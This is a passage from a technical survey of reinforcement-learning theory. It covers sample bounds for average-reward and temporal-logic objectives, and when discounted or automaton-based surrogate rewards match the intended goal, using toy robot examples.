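which makes this difference at most ε/12. In the dock example with ε = 0.1, γ is about 0.9992 and the effective horizon is 1,200 steps.

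With the standard bound for discounted reward, this method would need on the order of |S||A| · span/ε³ transitions. Zurek and Chen remove a factor of 1/ε by showing that the discounted total varies less than the standard analysis allows. In general, the total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so its variance can be of order 1/(1 − γ)². But under the optimal policy, the expected future reward differs between states by only about the span. If we divide the run into blocks whose length in steps equals the span, each block contributes a variance of order span², and about 1/((1 − γ) · span) blocks matter before discounting makes the rest negligible. The total variance is therefore of order span/(1 − γ), which is 12,000 in the example, compared with 1.44 million under the standard analysis.

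The algorithm needs an upper bound on the span to choose γ. If the bound is ten times too high, the algorithm still works but needs about ten times as many samples. If it is too low, the agent discounts the future too heavily and may learn the wrong policy.

### Environments with permanent mistakes

Knowing the span is not enough when an agent can get trapped. In an example from Zurek and Chen, one action earns 0.5 per step forever. Another earns 1 per step, but with probability 1/T at each step it leads to a state where the reward is always 0. The first action is better in the long run, and the span is 0 because the optimal policy earns its long-run average from the first step in every state. But an agent needs about T samples to see the trap once.

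Zurek and Chen therefore add a second parameter, the transient time. For a given policy and starting state, we take the expected number of steps before the agent enters a set of states that it will keep revisiting forever. The transient time is the largest such number over all deterministic memoryless policies and all starting states, and it equals T in the example. The optimal rate for general environments is then

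|S||A| · (span + transient time)/ε² transitions.

This result also covers reaching a goal. If the agent can't leave the goal, and the reward is 1 per step there and 0 elsewhere, the long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) shows that the span for this reward is at most the transient time, so the rate becomes |S||A| · transient time/ε². The room with two buttons has three states and two actions. If p is 0.001, its transient time is 1,000, and about 600,000 transitions are enough for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

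The transient time is finite in every finite environment, and a designer can sometimes bound it. If a robot can't recharge and its battery always runs out within 10,000 steps, no policy can have a transient time above 10,000. But if a rare fault can disable the robot, the transient time may be as long as the average wait for that fault, which is hard to estimate before the fault has happened.

### Learning without knowing the span

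Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) prove in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* that estimating the span first can take arbitrarily many samples, even when the span is only 1/2 and there are three states and two actions.

Their example amounts to a choice between two jobs. Job 1 pays 1/2 per step on average and job 2 pays R. The agent can move from job 2 to job 1 in one step, but to return it must go through a waiting room, where each attempt to get job 2 succeeds with probability p. If R is slightly below 1/2, the best policy is to settle in job 1, and the span is 1/2. If R is slightly above 1/2, the best policy is to wait for job 2, and the span is R(1 + p)/p, which is about 51 for p = 0.01. To find the span, the agent must determine which job pays more, which takes on the order of 1/(R − 1/2)² samples of the pay.

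The agent doesn't need this information to choose well. If R is 0.501, settling in job 1 loses only 0.001 in reward per step. So the example shows that the span can't be estimated, but leaves open whether an agent can find a good policy without knowing it.

Tuynman and colleagues propose estimating the diameter D, which an agent can do if it can get from every state to every other. Their algorithm first finds a number between D and 4D, then uses it as an upper bound on the span. It needs about |S||A|D/ε² + |S|²|A|D² transitions. The algorithm can waste transitions because D may be much larger than the span, as it is when the field's reward is 0.9.

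*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal span-based rate without requiring the span or an estimate of it. The algorithm collects n samples of every state–action pair and tries effective horizons from √n to n, doubling each time. For each horizon, it finds the best policy in the estimated environment, then calculates a lower bound on that policy's long-run average reward and an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. If the best lower and upper bounds are within ε of each other, it returns the policy with that lower bound. Otherwise, it doubles n and starts again. With high probability, it stops after about |S||A|(span + 1)/ε² transitions, up to logarithmic factors.

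The stopping rule works because the environment is weakly communicating, which makes the best long-run average reward the same from every state. The lower bound comes from the worst state and the upper bound from the best state. If the agent knows of a high-reward state but hasn't yet found a way into it, the bounds stay far apart and the agent keeps sampling until they eventually meet. In the room with two buttons, they would never meet, because an agent at the goal receives a reward of 1 per step forever and an agent in the pit receives 0.

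This result doesn't make average reward PAC-learnable, even in weakly communicating environments. The span can't be bounded in terms of |S| and |A|, so the user can't calculate beforehand how many samples the agent will need. But the agent can detect when it has finished, and the only assumption it needs about the environment is that no mistake is permanent. A designer can often judge whether this is true, for example if a person can always carry a stuck robot back to its dock.

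### Learning from one unbroken run

Rewards from a finite initial period don't affect a long-run average, so an agent can learn without resets in an environment without permanent mistakes. But it may have to spend a long time travelling to the states it needs to sample. Tuynman and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns this way can have a sample bound polynomial in |S|, |A| and the span. In their example, a robot earns its reward at a base. Very rarely it falls into a maze, and only one exact sequence of actions leads back. An agent that knows the sequence loses at most |S| steps, so the span is small. A learner needs on the order of |A|^(|S|−1)/ε steps, or about 2.6 million for 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1. The diameter is large because it includes the time to get from the base into the maze, even though an agent has no reason to go there.

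Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, gives an algorithm for this setting that needs no prior knowledge of the span, the diameter or the transition probabilities. Its bound is of order

|S||A|(span + 1)/ε² + |S||A|D/ε

plus a start-up cost of at most |S||A|D², again up to logarithms. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, and it matches the optimal rate with a generative model. Tuynman and colleagues had achieved |S||A|D²/ε² for small ε and left open whether |S||A|D/ε² was possible. Wang proves that it is when the required accuracy is high enough. If each action has at most two possible outcomes, any ε up to 1/32 will do.

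The algorithm saves steps by sampling some states more often than others. In a two-state example from Wang, the agent rarely enters the second state and spends only a fraction p/(1 + p) of its time there. Sampling both states equally often takes (1 + p)/(2p) steps per useful sample, or about 50 for p = 0.01. Sampling them in proportion to how often the agent visits them takes one step per useful sample and, by Wang's measure, covers the environment just as well. The algorithm learns suitable proportions during an initial period of exploration.

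A low-regret algorithm doesn't automatically solve this problem. With fixed-length episodes, picking one of the agent's past policies at random turns a regret bound into a PAC guarantee. Tuynman and colleagues show why this conversion fails for average reward. A policy can earn more than the optimal one for a million steps and still have a poor long-run average, so an agent can have low regret for a very long time while following it. To rule this out, the agent would have to know how long such a policy can keep earning more than the optimal one.

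### Temporal goals and the smallest transition probability

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) reduces temporal goals that no finite beginning can spoil, such as "check the gauge infinitely often", to average reward. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the best policy satisfies such a goal with probability 0 or 1. The method converges to an optimal policy without resets but has no sample bound.

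For other temporal goals, permanent mistakes matter and the agent needs more information. The simplest is a lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. An agent can use it to learn the transition graph, which records which transitions are possible. A possible transition stays unseen in N samples of its state–action pair with probability at most (1 − p_min)^N. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 conceivable transitions. If p_min is 0.01, about 900 samples of each pair are enough to see every possible transition with probability at least 0.95.

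The graph shows where an agent can get trapped, but not how long it takes to get anywhere. A lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities also limits this time, but only very loosely. Suppose a robot must pass ten checkpoints in a row, passes each with probability 0.1, and returns to the start whenever it fails. It needs more than 10¹⁰ steps on average. A budget based only on p_min must allow for this case, even if the actual environment is much easier. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm of this kind (Brázdil and colleagues, 2014) needs astronomical numbers of samples even on toy examples.

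The designer of a board game or a randomised network protocol chooses the probabilities and so knows p_min. For a robot on a slippery floor, some outcomes may have a probability of one in a billion, and nobody can rule out even rarer ones.

### Recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a parameter that measures waiting times directly, the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent visits every state of such a set twice within T steps. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the room with two buttons, with p = 0.001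 and ε = 0.1, it is about 2,300 steps, and the robot spends nearly all of them waiting for an exit to open.

The agent has to know T. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and optimistically assumes that any action tried too few times leads straight to success. It then computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps from the initial state and updates its counts. Such a policy either performs well or takes the agent to actions it still needs to try. When the policy can no longer reach any such action within T steps, the algorithm returns that policy, which is 6ε-optimal with high probability.

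For LTL goals, the agent runs this algorithm on combinations of environment states and automaton states. Wagner and colleagues bound the number of samples by |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For the two-button room this is about 7 × 10¹⁵, while the bound based on transient time gives 600,000. The gap arises because the T³/ε⁴ bound is much looser. The transient-time bound does assume a generative model, but that can't explain the gap here, because a robot that can reset can always sample the starting room.

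If the agent knows p_min but not T, it can use an upper bound on T that Perez and colleagues derive from p_min. For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 6 × 10¹¹ steps.

### Visiting a region infinitely often

Wagner and colleagues found a nearly optimal rate for recurrence goals, which ask the agent to visit some region infinitely often. They also allow a constraint. For example, a robot might have to maximise the probability that it keeps servicing a machine forever, while returning to its charger forever with probability at least 0.95. The robot may then do best by choosing randomly between two policies at the start and following the chosen one for the whole run.

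With a generative model, the number of samples per state–action pair is of order

1/p + (transient time)/ε²,

up to logarithms. Here p is a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities of transitions within regions where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. If p is 0.001, the transient time is 100 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 11,000 samples per pair. An earlier bound by Voloshin and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues quote, gives about 10⁸ for an environment with 10 states.

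The rate for average reward doesn't include the term 1/p, but Wagner and colleagues prove that the term is unavoidable for recurrence goals. Suppose a robot must check a gauge infinitely often. One action gives it a 50% chance of ending up beside a gauge for good and otherwise leaves it stranded. Another takes it to a building where it gets to check a gauge with probability β at each step. If β is 0, the first action is best. If β is one in a billion, the second action is certain to succeed, because the robot will check the gauge infinitely often. An agent needs about a billion samples to tell these cases apart, although the robot settles into its final region within two steps in both. If the objective were average reward, with a reward of 1 for each check, the difference between the cases would be negligible, because a robot that checks the gauge once in a billion steps has an average reward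 of almost zero.

Their algorithm takes an upper bound on the transient time as input. Without a bound, the agent can run the algorithm repeatedly on more and more data, each time assuming a longer transient time and aiming for a smaller ε. The policies converge to optimal ones with probability 1, but the agent never learns when the assumed time has become long enough.

### Expected conditional distance

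Recurrence time and transient time depend on every policy, including very bad ones, whereas the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced for reaching a goal, depends only on optimal policies. It is the average number of steps to the goal, counting only successful runs, under the fastest of the policies that have the highest probability of reaching it.

We can see the advantage by adding a third button to the two-button room. It opens only the trapdoor, with probability 10⁻⁸ per press.

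| Parameter | Two buttons, p = 0.001 | With the third button |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nonzero transition probability | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Recurrence time for ε = 0.1 | 2,300 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| Transient time | 1,000 | 10⁸ |
| Expected conditional distance | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The new button makes the first three parameters far worse, even though pressing it doesn't help the robot reach the goal.

If the agent knows that the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps that successful runs take to reach the goal, is at most L, it can replace "eventually reach the goal" with "reach the goal within 2L/ε steps". For L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 20,000 steps. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) justify this in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* using Markov's inequality. At most a fraction ε/2 of successful runs take longer than 2L/ε steps,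 so the deadline lowers the best policy's success probability by at most ε/2. The agent then runs a finite-horizon algorithm with a learning error of ε/2. The learned policy is ε-optimal for the original objective because its chance of eventually reaching the goal is at least its chance of reaching it by the deadline.

A designer is more likely to know this number than the others, since it requires only an idea of how long a competent agent would take. If the designer's guess is too low, the agent still learns a nearly optimal policy for the deadline it was given. For example, suppose the robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.001 per push, or jump across a pit, which works half the time. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 200 steps. The best plan is then to push 199 times and jump on the last step, which succeeds about 59% of the time, whereas pushing forever would succeed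 with certainty.

### Reaching a goal against an opponent

Asadi and colleagues extend this idea to two-player, turn-based games where one player tries to reach the goal and the other tries to prevent it. If the opponent also plays to win during the learning phase, learning is impossible in general. The opponent could end every practice game immediately by moving straight to the goal, and the first player would never see the rest of the environment. The players therefore have to explore together, but in this work they don't share their observations or use a common algorithm.

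The definition does not extend easily to games. Suppose the first player can either end the game with a 90% chance of reaching the goal or pass the turn to the opponent. The opponent can then either end the game with an 80% chance that the first player reaches the goal or stall, in which case the goal is reached with probability 0.001 at each step. Stalling forever is a mistake, because the first player is then certain to reach the goal. But with a deadline of 100 steps, stalling looks better for the opponent than ending the game, because the chance of reaching the goal in that time is below 10%. The deadline must be long enough to show that stalling is a mistake, even though a good opponent never makes it. Asadi and colleagues check five natural definitions and find that all of them give at most 2 for this game. Their own definition gives 1,001, because it takes the worst case over everything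 the opponent might do.

If the expected conditional distance is at most L, the number of samples is of order |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for 10 states, 4 actions, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

### Stopping without a budget

Statistical model checking methods estimate, from samples, the probability that a system satisfies a specification. For an unknown MDP, the agent usually samples transitions, calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability, and works out the lowest and highest success probabilities that the intervals allow. If these are more than ε apart, it collects more samples and repeats the calculation. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues developed an algorithm of this type for the objective of reaching a goal. A user can interrupt it at any time and read the current bounds, but it comes with no limit on the number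 of samples it may need.

Kueffner and colleagues study the case where the agent knows the transition graph. The graph lets the agent decide when to stop, because it can be sure that no unseen transition will overturn its conclusions, but it doesn't provide a budget. Suppose each button can open either exit, the good button opens the door nine times out of ten, and exits open with an unknown probability p per press. The graph is the same for every p above 0 and whichever button is good, but an agent still needs at least about 1/p presses to learn anything. If the agent knows p_min instead, it can set aside part of its allowed error probability for learning the graph first.

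Kueffner and colleagues found a statistical flaw in most published versions of this method, which calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each round and stop when the result is precise enough. Each interval has a 95% chance of being right if the number of samples is fixed beforehand, but here the data determine when the agent stops. Because the agent checks after every round, it has many chances to stop on a wrong interval. Kueffner and colleagues show that, for some stopping rules, the final interval is wrong with probability 1.

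A simple fix is to allow an error probability of 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on, so that the total stays below 5%. This is wasteful because it treats the rounds as unrelated, even though each round reuses data from earlier ones. Confidence sequences avoid this waste. They are sequences of intervals that are all simultaneously correct with probability 95%, however long the agent continues. With these and a more efficient way of combining sampling and calculation, Kueffner and colleagues needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the best earlier tool.

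Regret is another way to measure progress when there is no budget. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives an online algorithm whose average regret per episode tends to zero. Once the agent knows the transition graph, the method turns any LTL goal into the problem of reaching one set of states while avoiding another. To learn the graph, the method needs a known lower bound on the transition probabilities.

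## When does optimising a learnable substitute achieve the intended objective?

A designer who knows too little about the environment to make a long-run objective learnable can give the agent a learnable substitute, usually called a surrogate objective. The PAC guarantee then applies to the surrogate, so the agent very probably finds a policy that scores well on it. Whether that policy also does what the designer wanted depends on the environment.

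### Choosing a water penalty

Rewards are the most common surrogate. For the slippery robot that must reach the goal and stay dry, only a limited range of water penalties works well, and that range shifts with the discount factor. Yang uses the standard term "reward hacking" for this failure, in which the agent exploits the rewards without achieving the true objective.

A smaller example shows where these limits come from. Suppose a robot has three options. It can stay where it is. It can take a short route that crosses water at step 2 and reaches the goal at step 4. Or it can take a long route that reaches the goal at step 10, with a probability q of slipping into water at step 5. The goal is worth 1, a step on water costs c, and the discount factor is γ. The expected totals are

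- staying: 0
- short route: γ⁴ − cγ²
- long route: γ¹⁰ − qcγ⁵

The robot can reach the goal dry only by the long route. It chooses that route if the penalty c is between (γ⁴ − γ¹⁰)/(γ² − qγ⁵) and γ⁵/q. For γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, any penalty between 0.41 and 5.9 works. If q is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.60 and 1.18. If q is 0.8, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to rule out the short route also makes the robot stay at home. Raising γ to 0.99 makes penalties between 0.26 and 1.19 work for this q. But a designer who doesn't know q can't tell which case applies.

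### Rewards from an automaton

If the objective is an LTL formula, a program can derive the rewards from it by converting the formula into a finite automaton, tracking the automaton's state alongside the environment's, and rewarding transitions that count towards acceptance. Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first such scheme in 2014 for model-free methods such as Q-learning, which don't estimate transition probabilities.

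Sadigh and colleagues used a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses transitions in G infinitely often and transitions in B only finitely often. They picked one pair and gave a reward for every transition in G and a much larger penalty for every transition in B. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for some pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, every reward-maximising policy does too.

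*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. In the first, four cells form a square. A robot starts in one corner and must never enter the opposite one. To satisfy the formula, it must eventually stay forever in either of the other two cells, the docks. It can rest or move, but it can't control whether a move takes it along the row or the column. Moving once and then resting always satisfies the formula. But each dock has its own Rabin pair, so the robot gets reward for resting at one particular dock. If the first move leads to the other dock, the robot gets more reward by moving on, which may take it into the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, the reward-maximising policy satisfies the formula with probability 2/3.

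Their second counterexample relies on rewards adding up. Suppose a robot must check a gauge infinitely often. One policy always checks it every ten steps. Another has a 50% chance of checking it at every step and a 50% chance of never checking it. If each check gives a reward of 1, the second policy averages 0.5 per step and the first only 0.1, even though the second fails the task half the time. Hasanbeig and colleagues later proposed a scheme that gives a fixed reward whenever a different kind of automaton reaches an accepting state. Alur and colleagues note that this scheme doesn't always lead to the best policy either.

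### A random exit

That different kind is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. It has no set B of transitions to avoid, so the designer doesn't have to balance rewards against penalties. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) favours it for learning because a Rabin condition is difficult, perhaps impossible, to turn into a reward.

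The automaton compensates for its simpler condition by guessing. For "F G up", it has to guess a moment after which the pole never falls again, and a fall after that moment rules out acceptance. The agent makes this guess as an extra action, and if the guess is wrong, it can try a different one in the next episode.

Hahn and colleagues add an exit to the environment. At every accepting transition, the run ends in the exit with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its probability of reaching the exit. A run that would accept infinitely often reaches it with probability 1, however rarely it accepts. A run that would accept only k times reaches it with probability 1 − ζ^k, which is at most k(1 − ζ), so a few early acceptances add little to this probability when ζ is close to 1.

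How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment, through two numbers that the agent doesn't know. The first, f, is the largest expected number of acceptances under any policy before it settles into its final set of states. The second, d, is the gap between the best success probability and the next best. Hahn and colleagues prove that if (1 − ζ)f < d, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the exit also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

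If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory, but a small ζ can still fail in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested an environment with two chains of states. One accepts at every step but ends in failure, while the other accepts only at the end and always succeeds. If ζ is 0.5, twenty acceptances lead to the exit with probability 0.999999, which is almost indistinguishable from 1. After 20,000 episodes of Q-learning, the agent still rated the two chains equally unless ζ was close to 1.

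This surrogate isn't learnable. For "eventually reach the goal", the automaton accepts at every step after the first visit, so the agent reaches the exit exactly when it reaches the goal, which makes the surrogate equivalent to the original objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method of proving learnability also covers this scheme, but it does so only if the reward for reaching the exit is discounted.

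In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) address the long training episodes that are needed because the agent reaches the exit very late. Their new version gives a reward at each acceptance and discounts the future only at those steps. *Eventual discounting*, a later variant from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), also discounts only at steps with a positive reward. Because waiting does not reduce the return in either version, the agent can still put off success indefinitely, and both surrogates remain unlearnable.

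### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, discount waiting as well. The score of a trajectory is

κ(w) = R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …,

where each s combines an environment state with an automaton state. At accepting states, the reward R is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor Γ is γ_B. At all other states, R is 0 and Γ is γ, which is closer to 1. The score is always between 0 and 1.

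Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. A trajectory that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every n steps scores

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ^(n−1)).

With these values, the policy that reliably checks the robot's gauge every ten steps scores 0.991, while the gamble scores 0.5, so the agent now prefers the reliable policy. But if the reliable policy checks only every 1,000 steps, its score falls to 0.504, and with slightly longer gaps the agent prefers the gamble again.

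Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's value tends to its probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factors γ and γ_B approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. So once γ passes some threshold, the best policy for the surrogate also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Like the threshold for ζ, this one depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

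In one experiment, a robot that slipped sideways on 20% of its moves had to settle in a safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had found a longer route that avoids this risk almost surely. The safe cells were only a few moves away, so discounting hardly affected the comparison between routes.

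Yang and colleagues prove that this surrogate is learnable by showing that it is computable. Rewards after step H can add at most γ^H to the score, because γ is the larger factor, so a program can stop once γ^H is small enough. A trajectory's score is that of its best sequence of guesses in hindsight, so the program also tries every sequence of guesses up to step H and takes the highest score. With γ = 0.99999, H must be about 340,000 for an accuracy of 1/30.

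Alur and colleagues show how to convert several discount factors into one. The agent uses γ everywhere, but at accepting states it ends the run with probability 1 − γ_B/γ, which has the same effect on later rewards as the smaller factor γ_B. A step that ends the run gives no reward, so the agent multiplies the rewards at those states by γ/γ_B to keep their expected value the same. The agent can decide whether to end a run by flipping a biased coin, without knowledge of the environment, so it can use any standard algorithm for discounted reward.

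### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, a variant that puts the discounting into the formula. Each temporal operator has its own probability θ of expiring at each step. "F_θ goal" is true if the robot reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "G_θ safe" is true if every state is safe until the operator expires. A trajectory's score is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true. For "F_θ goal", a trajectory that first reaches the goal at step k scores (1 − θ)^k, the same as a discounted reward with γ = 1 − θ would give.

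If all the operators expire at the same step, nothing after that step can change the result. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that geometric LTL is continuous. The operators all expire together at any given step with a probability equal to the product of their θs, so trajectories that agree for H steps have scores within

(1 − θ₁θ₂ … θ_m)^H

of each other, where m is the number of operators. To approximate a score, a program goes through every combination of expiry times up to H and adds up the probabilities of those that make the formula true. Geometric LTL is therefore computable, and so it is learnable.

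The bound can be very loose. For "F_θ goal ∧ G_θ ¬water" with both θs equal to 0.01, it gives a horizon of about 34,000 steps for an accuracy of 1/30. But the two operators don't have to expire at the same step. The chance that at least one lasts longer than H steps is at most 2 · 0.99^H, so 408 steps are enough.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies another logic in which each temporal operator has a discount factor. To avoid policies that need infinite memory, the paper also examines the case where all operators share the same factor.

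### What discounting gives up

These surrogates are learnable because they give almost no weight to late events. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability p at each step, so that it is certain to get there eventually. If reaching the goal at step t is worth γ^t, the expected value is

pγ + (1 − p)pγ² + (1 − p)²pγ³ + … = pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ).

| Chance of reaching the goal per step | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.999999 |
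|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| Horizon for an accuracy of 1/30 | 339 steps | 34,000 steps | 3.4 million steps |

The true probability of success is 1 in every case.

These values matter when the robot has an alternative. Suppose it can also jump across a pit, which takes one step and works half the time. At γ = 0.99, the jump is worth 0.495. Pushing a door that opens with probability p is worth more only if p is above 0.0099. If the door is less likely to open than that, the robot jumps and fails half the time, although it would have been certain to succeed eventually if it had kept pushing.

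Discounting makes the objective "always stay safe" too lenient. If a floor collapses with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step, a robot that stays on it will certainly fall eventually. But at γ = 0.99, staying scores 0.9999, higher than moving to a place that has a 99% chance of being safe forever.

A designer can choose γ safely with a rough idea of how long success takes. Let V(π) be the probability that policy π reaches the goal and D(π) its discounted value. D(π) is never more than V(π). Suppose the successful runs of some best policy π* take L steps on average. Because γ^t is a convex function of t, Jensen's inequality gives

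D(π*) ≥ γ^L · V(π*) ≥ V(π*) − L(1 − γ).

If the agent learns a policy within ε/2 of the best discounted value, its chance of reaching the goal is at most L(1 − γ) + ε/2 below the best possible, where L is the expected conditional distance, which a designer can also use to choose a safe deadline. Setting γ = 1 − ε/(2L) makes the policy ε-optimal for the original objective. For L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives γ = 0.99995.

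A designer who doesn't know L might choose a γ extremely close to 1, but learning then requires more samples. Kazemi and colleagues also point out that learning algorithms converge slowly and can become unstable as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99999, wasting one step reduces the value by only 0.001%, and a neural network that estimates values may not be precise enough to detect that difference between actions.

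### Why no discounted surrogate is always right

A better surrogate can't remove this trade-off. For any PAC-learnable surrogate, there is some ε for which no fixed tolerance ε′ guarantees, in every environment, that each ε′-optimal policy for the surrogate is ε-optimal for "eventually reach the goal". If every ε had such a tolerance, an agent could learn the surrogate to within ε′ and would have a PAC guarantee for reaching the goal, which is impossible.

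Even a policy with the highest possible surrogate score may not be best for the original objective. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can't guarantee that it is, if the designer has to choose the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. Their proof uses a choice like the one between the jump and the door. First suppose the jump always works and the door is locked. The rewards must then favour jumping by some margin, or a robot that maximised them might never reach the goal. Now suppose the jump is occasionally fatal and the door opens very rarely. The best policy is to keep pushing the door. But the first part of a trajectory determines almost all of its discounted total, and the door almost certainly stays shut during that part. The totals hardly change, so a robot that maximises them still jumps.

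The proof covers rewards that depend on the robot's whole history, and a similar argument works for safety. The proof requires the jump to fail only occasionally, so the policy that maximises these rewards may be nearly optimal. But with an ordinary discounted reward for reaching the goal, the loss can be almost total. If the jump works 1% of the time and the door opens with probability 10⁻⁶, then at γ = 0.99 the jump is worth 0.0099 and the door only 0.0001.

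Alur and colleagues also consider designers who modify the environment, as the random exit does, with the agent taking at most one step in the real environment for each step in the modified one. No such translation from "always stay safe" to discounted reward ensures that sufficiently good policies for the reward are nearly optimal for safety, even if "sufficiently good" may depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The obstacle is that the safety objective is not robust. In the example of the robot on a ledge, a change of one part in a billion reverses which policy is safest. The modified versions of the two ledge environments would still be almost identical, so a policy that is optimal for the discounted reward in one would be nearly optimal in the other. If the translation worked, the corresponding policy in the real environment would be nearly optimal for safety on both ledges,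 which is impossible.

### Translating to average reward

Average reward doesn't devalue late events, so it can represent "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" exactly. For the second, Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine that records whether the robot has visited the goal, so the translation to average reward works even if the robot can leave the goal.

"Check the gauge infinitely often" is harder, because an average depends on how frequent the checks are. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is state labels, such as "gauge", works for this objective in every environment. For any such machine, a robot can check the gauge so rarely that it earns barely more than if it never checked. A policy that checks constantly but has a small risk of failure then earns more than one that is certain to keep checking at long intervals.

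Le and colleagues solved this problem with machines that take the actual states and actions as input. Their translation covers every ω-regular objective, meaning every objective a Rabin automaton can recognise, including all of LTL. They first show that the machine needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it stays away forever, just like a car that never went. Rewards that depend only on the current transition give both cars the same long-run average, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

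Their construction is easiest to follow when the agent knows the transition graph. The machine tracks the formula's automaton and identifies regions where the agent can satisfy the formula by staying forever. For each state in such a region, it prescribes one action, chosen so that a robot that follows the prescription keeps returning to the gauge. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot deviates and 0 from then on, so the reward no longer depends on how often the robot checks the gauge. The prescription is necessary because rewarding the robot just for being in the region would not make it check the gauge. If it could move freely between two rooms and the gauge were in one of them, it could stay in the other and still collect the full reward.

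If the agent doesn't know the graph, the machine also records every transition seen so far and bases its prescriptions on that record. An agent that has deviated from these prescriptions gets another chance whenever it discovers a new transition. Le and colleagues prove that every ε-optimal policy for the resulting average reward is ε-optimal for the original objective.

To be this accurate, the machine needs a separate state for each set of transitions that might have occurred so far. With 10 environment states, 4 actions and a two-state automaton, there are 800 possible transitions, so there are up to 2^800 such sets. If the agent knows the graph, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

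Average reward is also not PAC-learnable. Le and colleagues therefore solve a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. With probability 1, every policy after some point in the sequence is optimal, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that point. The algorithms that learn average reward without prior knowledge don't help here, because they assume that no mistake is permanent. Even if a car can always drive back to where it started, the machine can't return from "visited twice" to "visited once".

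Kazemi and colleagues avoid this last problem for goals that a trajectory can still meet after any finite beginning. If the agent can get from every state of the environment to every other, their reward machine is designed so that it can also do this in the environment and machine combined. Their method therefore needs no resets. A designer can put any formula φ that some trajectory satisfies into this form by replacing it with "F φ", which requires φ to hold from some point onward. But this can change the objective. "Always stay safe" becomes "eventually stay safe forever", which a robot can satisfy after any finite number of falls.

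## What can be promised for objectives that no program can evaluate?

A designer can give the agent a sequence of learnable objectives, each closer than the last to the intended one, instead of a single surrogate. Solving discounted problems with γ approaching 1 already works this way. Yang extends the idea to objectives in general, with a notation for objectives that no program can evaluate and a weaker guarantee for learning them.

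### Writing an objective as a limit

No program can evaluate "eventually reach the goal" to a known accuracy, but a program can check "reach the goal within n steps". On every trajectory, the two scores are equal once n is large enough. The program for the n-step version, together with the instruction to let n go to infinity, therefore completely describes the original objective.

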